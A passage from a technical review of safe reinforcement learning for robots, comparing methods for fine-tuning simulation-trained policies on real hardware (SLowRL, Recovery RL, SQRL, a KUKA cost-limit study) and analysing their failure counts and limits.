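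Discarding the candidate returns the robot to its conservative policy, which is safe on the slippery floor. But the algorithm never restores a discarded candidate, so if the floor dries, the robot can't go back to the policy that suited the dry floor. To handle changing floors, the algorithm would need to average over only recent episodes and allow discarded candidates to return. The theorem doesn't cover either change, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave shifts in the distribution of tasks to future work.

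SOOPER can react within an episode because it counts cost as it arises. Suppose the budget is 10 and the conservative policy now incurs 3 units of cost to finish the episode, while the old model predicts 1. Ignoring discounting, the learning policy keeps control until it has used 9 units, and the episode ends at a cost of 12, exceeding the budget by the error in the model's estimate. This helps limit costs that build up gradually, such as wear or time spent too close to people. It helps much less with collisions, because no cost is counted until the accident happens.

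The model may recover slowly if the dynamics change again. In Wendl and colleagues' theory, each episode can only narrow the set of plausible dynamics, so after a second change the set may no longer contain the true dynamics. The networks may also agree on a wrong prediction in familiar states, which would keep the uncertainty penalty small. Returning to the original, wider set would restore the initial caution, but, as with the gatekeeper methods, only after errors had appeared.

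Dejavu has a different weakness, because each promotion replaces the baseline. After several promotions, the current policy may be safe only under the dynamics in which it passed its test. The algorithm doesn't retest it and may keep certifying candidates with data from before the change. The lifetime guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes fixed dynamics. An operator could keep the original conservative policy in reserve, continuously monitor the current policy's cost, and discard all older data when the robot has to fall back. The reserve policy would also have to be safe under the new dynamics, which the certificate for the original environment doesn't establish.

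## Fine-tuning a simulation-trained policy on a real robot

The methods in the last section can need hundreds of thousands of episodes, or tens of hours of data, before they allow a faster policy. A team fine-tuning a policy on a real robot often has only an hour or two. A fall may also break the robot, and even if it doesn't, someone has to pick the robot up before learning can continue.

### What a failure costs on hardware

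*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime. If each failure takes two minutes to clear up, 20 failures use up 40 minutes of a one-hour session.

*Robotic World Model* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy with the help of a learned model of the robot. During simulated online learning, the policy often exploited small errors in the model, which led to more than 20 collisions on average. The paper gives these collisions as a reason for not yet training on hardware. Automatic training would also need a recovery policy that can return the robot to its starting state, which is hard for large robots such as the four-legged ANYmal D.

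Hardware also limits which costs a robot can measure. A simulator provides exact contact forces, but many real robots have no sensors for them. For its tests on the Unitree Go1, *SPiDR* therefore defined the cost using joint positions, which the robot measures accurately. A step had a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outermost 25% of its range.

Many hardware studies count failures without stating a cost budget. The count is still an observed cost, but someone has to choose a limit to judge whether it is acceptable. For example, an average of two falls per session is within a budget of five but exceeds a budget of one.

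### The low-rank adapter in SLowRL

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, fine-tune trotting and jumping policies for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. They freeze all the weights of the simulation-trained policy and train a small addition to each layer, called a low-rank adapter. The technique, known as LoRA, comes from work on large language models. If x is the input to a layer and W₀ its frozen weight matrix, the layer computes

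h = W₀x + (α/ρ)BAx

where α is a fixed scale. For a layer with k inputs and m outputs, A has size ρ × k and B has size m × ρ. The number ρ is the rank, and SLowRL uses a rank of 1. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 frozen weights, while its adapter has only 512. Over the whole network, the adapters reduce the number of trainable weights by about 99%.

A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the robot's first policy is exactly the one from the simulator. Setting B back to zero at any time restores that policy. This is useful if fine-tuning goes wrong, although the original policy may be unsafe on the real robot.

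With a rank of 1, Ax is a single number, a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. The adapter shifts the layer's outputs in a direction set by B, in proportion to this number. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that this restriction keeps out destabilising updates and acts as an "intrinsic safety filter". But it limits only the form of the change, not its size, because it puts no bound on B.

The restriction also doesn't remove the drift that reward-only training causes. At a constrained optimum, the reward gradient is λ times the cost gradient. Write G for the cost gradient with respect to one layer's weights, and take α = ρ. Because B starts at zero, the first gradient step of size η changes only B, and the cost changes by

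ΔJ_c ≈ ηλ|GAᵀ|²

This can't be negative, so a low-rank update, like a full one, raises the cost of a policy that is exactly at its budget or at best leaves it unchanged. SLowRL's training objective has no separate cost constraint, so its explicit protection has to come from elsewhere.

### The trigger and the recovery policy

A filter monitors the robot's state at every time step. If it predicts that the robot will leave the safe region, for example by tilting too far forwards or sideways, it overrides the task policy with a recovery policy, which brings the robot back to a stable upright position. Unlike the conservative policies in the last section, the recovery policy doesn't attempt the task, so the same one can protect the robot during both trotting and jumping.

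Daneshmand and colleagues train the recovery policy in simulation with varied masses, frictions and external pushes. Each episode starts from a different state within the robot's operating range. The policy receives a reward for approaching the upright position and a large penalty if the episode ends in failure.

People set the boundaries of the safe region, so errors in a learned critic cannot shift them, but the right boundaries still depend on the dynamics. If the braking robot is moving at 2 m/s and brakes fully when an obstacle is 0.3 m away, it stops in time at a friction coefficient of 0.8 but not at 0.4. Similarly, a tilt limit may be too loose if a slippery floor reduces the angle from which the robot can regain its balance. The recovery policy may also fail if the real dynamics are unlike any in its training.

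Daneshmand and colleagues call the hand-designed region a significant limitation. They write that learning the region purely in simulation is often ineffective because its boundaries don't match real contact dynamics, but they give no figures for this. They hope to learn it on the robot instead.

### Failure counts in simulation

The table gives the average number of failures, such as falls and crashes, during fine-tuning over four random seeds.

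| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with filter and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

Daneshmand and colleagues don't say whether these counts are simulated or real, but the counts almost certainly come from simulation. In the simulated runs, they transferred the policy from one simulator, Isaac, to another, MuJoCo, which handles contacts differently. They report trotting results only for this transfer. Their robot experiment covers only jumping and compares SLowRL with full fine-tuning that also had the safety mechanism.

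The accompanying text doesn't match the table in two places. For jumping with protected full fine-tuning, the text gives 27 failures and the table gives 17.5. The text also gives zero failures for SLowRL on every seed, but the table's average of 2 for jumping means eight failures over the four runs.

According to the table's figures, the filter and recovery policy prevented about half of the failures in trotting and three quarters of those in jumping. Switching from full fine-tuning to the adapter prevented most of the rest. But no run used the adapter without the filter and recovery policy, so the experiment can't show whether low-rank updates are safe on their own. The learning rates also differed (0.01 for the adapter and 0.001 for full fine-tuning) because the researchers tuned each separately. The table doesn't show how often the recovery policy intervened.

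Four runs are also too few to show that failures are rare. Even if half of all trotting runs included a fall, four runs would all be free of falls about 6% of the time.

A second measurement supports the idea that the adapter avoids jerky control. Daneshmand and colleagues tracked how much the action changed from one step to the next. During fine-tuning, this fell by 89% for trotting with SLowRL and by 39% with full fine-tuning. For jumping, it fell by 36% and 6%, respectively.

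### Training time and the robot experiment

The paper's headline 46.5% reduction in fine-tuning time also appears to come from simulation. It is the mean of the reductions for trotting (38%) and jumping (55%), both measured in the transfer between simulators.

Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the faster learning to fewer falls and restarts, but the adapter and its higher learning rate are more likely causes. In their own comparison, full fine-tuning learned at nearly the same pace with and without the safety mechanism.

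The experiments also compared adapter ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Rank 1 was the first to regain the original performance, after 75 minutes, and the higher ranks had not overtaken it after 230 minutes. All ranks used the same learning rate, so the larger adapters might have done better with a lower one.

On the real Go2, 60 minutes of fine-tuning with SLowRL raised the average jumping reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the safety mechanism levelled off near −15. The timing of the robot's foot contacts also became 9% more consistent. The tests were on flat ground, and a motion-capture system measured the robot's position and speed. The paper gives no separate count of falls on the robot, so the hardware experiment is evidence of faster adaptation but not of fewer failures.

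### A critic that has not adapted to real data

Fine-tuning can make a policy worse even when the task stays the same. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in more than 100 training runs on three robots. A Franka Panda arm had to grasp and lift a cube using camera images, a Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a small race car had to park at a goal.

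The experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy (the actor) together with a critic that estimates future reward. After the move to the real robot, the critic's estimates still reflect the simulator, so the actor shifts towards actions that the critic overrates. These actions take the robot into states where the critic's estimates are even less reliable, which leads to further errors. In a simulated example with only a mild change in dynamics, the critic widely overestimated future reward while the policy's performance collapsed.

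A simplified analysis shows how to interrupt this spiral. Suppose the training algorithm updates the critic M times before each update of the actor. The error that the critic introduces into the actor's update is then at most

β × C × qᴹ × e

where e is the critic's error before the M updates, q is the largest share of it that can survive one update, C measures how strongly critic errors affect the actor, and β is the actor's learning rate. If q = 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave 12%. Reducing β by a factor of 30 as well makes the bound about 220 times smaller. The analysis assumes that the critic is already close enough to its target for each update to reduce the error, so it explains the failure without guaranteeing that the remedy works.

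In simulation, As and colleagues tested the remedy under changed dynamics. They reduced the ground friction for the Go1 and the Unitree G1 humanoid, replaced the Panda's cube with a soft ball, and gave the race car more realistic tyre friction. Learning became much more stable as they increased M from 1 to 20 and reduced the actor's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001. On the real robots, delaying the actor updates improved the policy in all three tasks, whereas updating the actor after every critic update improved it in none.

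### Old data and warm starts

The critic also adapts more smoothly if its training data change gradually. One option is to mix old data with new, starting at half and half in most of the experiments and gradually raising the share of new data to 100%. Phasing out simulator data matters because its transitions follow the wrong dynamics. On all three robots, performance also improved as the researchers reused data from earlier real training runs.

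If the old data are no longer available, the robot can run the initial policy unchanged for a few episodes before learning starts. This warm start lasted 20 episodes on the Panda and five on each of the other robots. Without it, performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the race car, while the Panda learned well either way. With all the measures in place, the Panda reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets.

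The Go1 experiment deliberately started from a limited policy, which had practised forward and backward speeds of up to 0.5 m/s in simulation and then had to handle a wider range of commands. A policy that had practised speeds of up to 1.5 m/s in simulation transferred well without further learning. Daneshmand and colleagues also deliberately started from a fragile policy when they counted failures. Neither result shows how much fine-tuning would improve a well-prepared policy.

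The 2026 study by As and colleagues reports reward and success but doesn't report falls or safety costs, and people handled resets and safety. A drop in the Go1's reward may well have included falls, but the plots don't show falls separately. Steps that stabilize learning can also conflict with a cost budget. Suppose a change in dynamics raises a policy's cost to 45 per episode when the budget is 25. A warm start of five episodes then adds 100 to the positive violation before any correction begins, and a slower actor takes longer to reduce the cost afterwards.

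### Safety critics carried over from earlier training

Earlier work tried to prevent failures during fine-tuning with a safety critic trained beforehand, as in SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues. If the critic's filter rejects every action sampled from the policy, SQRL picks the least risky one, which usually steadies the robot but hinders the task.

SQRL's critic gives little weight to failures more than a few steps ahead. With its default safety discount of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has an estimated risk of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. That is below the default threshold of 0.1, so the filter allows the action. This short horizon may be enough for a robot that can regain its balance in a few steps, but not for one that needs half a second to brake.

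All the SQRL experiments took place in simulation, and the main test of changed dynamics raised foot friction by 25%. The paper lists real-world manipulation as future work.

The Recovery RL experiments, by contrast, included a physical robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a task policy to maximise reward without regard to safety, and a recovery policy to minimise the risk estimated by a safety critic. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded constraint violations, which people can collect under supervision, and both continue to learn from new experience.

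The task policy needs to learn that its risky proposals don't work. Suppose it proposes to speed up near an obstacle and the recovery policy brakes. The algorithm records the result of braking as if speeding up had caused it. The task policy then learns that such proposals bring the robot to a stop, and it can learn to take another route.

The da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot, had to avoid obstacles using overhead camera images. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and 2 to 20 times as many in six simulated tasks. These ratios don't show the total number of violations, which matters more when each one damages the robot.

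### Does a simulator-trained critic inherit the simulator's errors?

Daneshmand and colleagues object that a safety critic trained in simulation is also subject to the gap between simulation and reality. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, makes the related point that a policy may still succeed at its task on a real robot while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds.

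The objection applies most strongly to a critic that stays fixed. Recovery RL updates its critic during learning, so real data can correct the critic's errors, though possibly only after some violations. In an ablation of SQRL, training the safety critic further during fine-tuning increased the reward because the critic became less pessimistic. That run changed the robot's target speed, not its dynamics, so it doesn't directly test the objection.

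Daneshmand and colleagues came closer to a test with their reward critic. When they froze it after switching simulators and adapted only the actor, the policy failed to learn a good gait. The critic's final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when they adapted both the actor and the critic.

There is also evidence that a simulator's values can remain useful. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, keep a value function V from the simulator and use it to change the reward on a real Franka arm:

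r̄ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The robot earns extra reward for reaching states that had high values in simulation. It optimises this reward over only one to four steps, so real data determine which actions lead to those states. Within an hour, the arm succeeded every time at hammering a nail and pushing a puck. After two hours, it succeeded 70% of the time at inserting a table leg. Policies transferred directly from simulation did poorly at these tasks.

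These results don't contradict the objection, because the method of Yin and colleagues mainly needs the simulator to rank states usefully. A safety filter also needs accurate risk estimates, since it compares them with a threshold. For example, the braking robot's critic from friction 0.8 ranks 1 m/s as no riskier than 2 m/s. That ranking is still correct at friction 0.4, but the critic's estimate of zero risk at 2 m/s is wrong. A recovery policy only has to find safer states, so it may transfer better than the threshold that decides when to use it.

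None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean counting violations on the same real robot with a frozen safety critic and with an updated one.

### A robot arm with a stated cost limit

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy on a real KUKA arm under an explicit limit on cost. The arm used two joints to reach one of four targets and stay there. If either joint reached a preset angle, the episode stopped and the policy incurred a cost equal to the distance from the target times the number of steps left. This automatic stop also let the researchers run unsafe policies without the joints turning past that angle.

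In simulation, the limit was an average cost of 0.12 per step. For training on the robot, the researchers cut it to a tenth of that to discourage risky exploration. Their algorithm chooses each update according to the measured cost:

- If the cost is clearly over the limit, the update only reduces cost.
- If it is clearly under the limit, the update only increases reward.
- If it is close to the limit, the update combines both aims. When the two gradients conflict, the algorithm first removes from each the part that works against the other.

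The full method also uses elastic weight consolidation, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the one trained in simulation. The cost critic does not have this penalty and continues to adapt to real data.

Josifovski and colleagues compared reward-only training with safe training, each with and without elastic weight consolidation. They trained the policy on four targets in turn, with ten updates per target and ten episodes per update. Each run therefore had 400 episodes of at most 10 seconds, or up to 67 minutes of movement. They averaged the results over five seeds.

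Both reward-only versions slightly improved the reward at first, then began to overshoot the target and hit the joint limits, and did not recover. Elastic weight consolidation alone didn't prevent this. This is good evidence from a real robot that training on reward can make a policy less safe. The reward may be part of the cause. It is minus the distance to the target at every step, so hitting a joint limit, which ends the episode, avoids all further negative reward, and only the cost offsets this.

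With the cost included, both versions stayed within the original limit on average and moved towards the stricter one. The arm approached targets more slowly, or kept its distance when a target was close to a joint limit. Without elastic weight consolidation, the policy adapted faster to each new target but did worse on the others. Only the full method improved on the original policy across all four targets, judged by reward and cost together.

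In a second task, the arm had to grasp a box without hitting the stand or reaching its joint limits. After 100 training episodes, the success rate on the real robot had risen from 20% to 60%, and the average cost had fallen to zero. With five seeds, these rates may represent as few as one and three successful grasps out of five.

The method assumes that the real dynamics lie within the range of the simulated ones, and it can't detect when they don't. It also constrains only the average cost, so the robot can still reach a joint limit in individual episodes.

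### Protection outside the learned policy

A separate safety module can enforce a constraint that a fine-tuned policy would otherwise violate. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) tested this on a physical air-hockey robot with Octo, a general-purpose robot policy. Octo's constraint violations grew as fine-tuning continued, even though the fine-tuning data contained safe expert demonstrations. With a safety module called ATACOM, the robot stayed within its constraints at every stage of fine-tuning and still scored often. The experiment measured the largest violation in each trajectory, which suits a state-wise constraint better than an average does. It tested only saved versions of the policy, so the results don't cover violations that occur while a robot learns by trial and error.

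### What the studies protected and counted

The table compares four studies that fine-tuned policies on real robots.

| Study | Protection on the robot | What the researchers measured | Time on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daneshmand and colleagues | state trigger and recovery policy | reward and gait; failure counts apparently only in simulation | 60 minutes |
| As and colleagues (2026) | human supervision | reward and task success | about 10 minutes for the arm |
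| Yin and colleagues | no cost constraint | task success | 1 to 2 hours |
| Josifovski and colleagues | cost limit and automatic stop | reward, average cost and grasp success | up to 67 minutes of movement |

Of the studies in this section, only the KUKA study compares a measured cost with a stated limit. SOOPER's race-car test, described in the last section, also did this, while the SafeDPA car tests counted safe runs. Tangri and Calliess also state a cost limit, but their experiments use a second simulator in place of the real robot.

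In all four studies in the table, the main change in dynamics was the move from the simulator to the robot. None tested a further change, such as a heavier payload, partway through fine-tuning. If a robot had stored 95 real episodes before such a change and five after it, a critic that sampled them evenly would get only 5% of its data from the new dynamics. Treating the 95 episodes as old data and restarting the half-and-half mixture would raise that share to 50%, but the robot would first have to detect the change.
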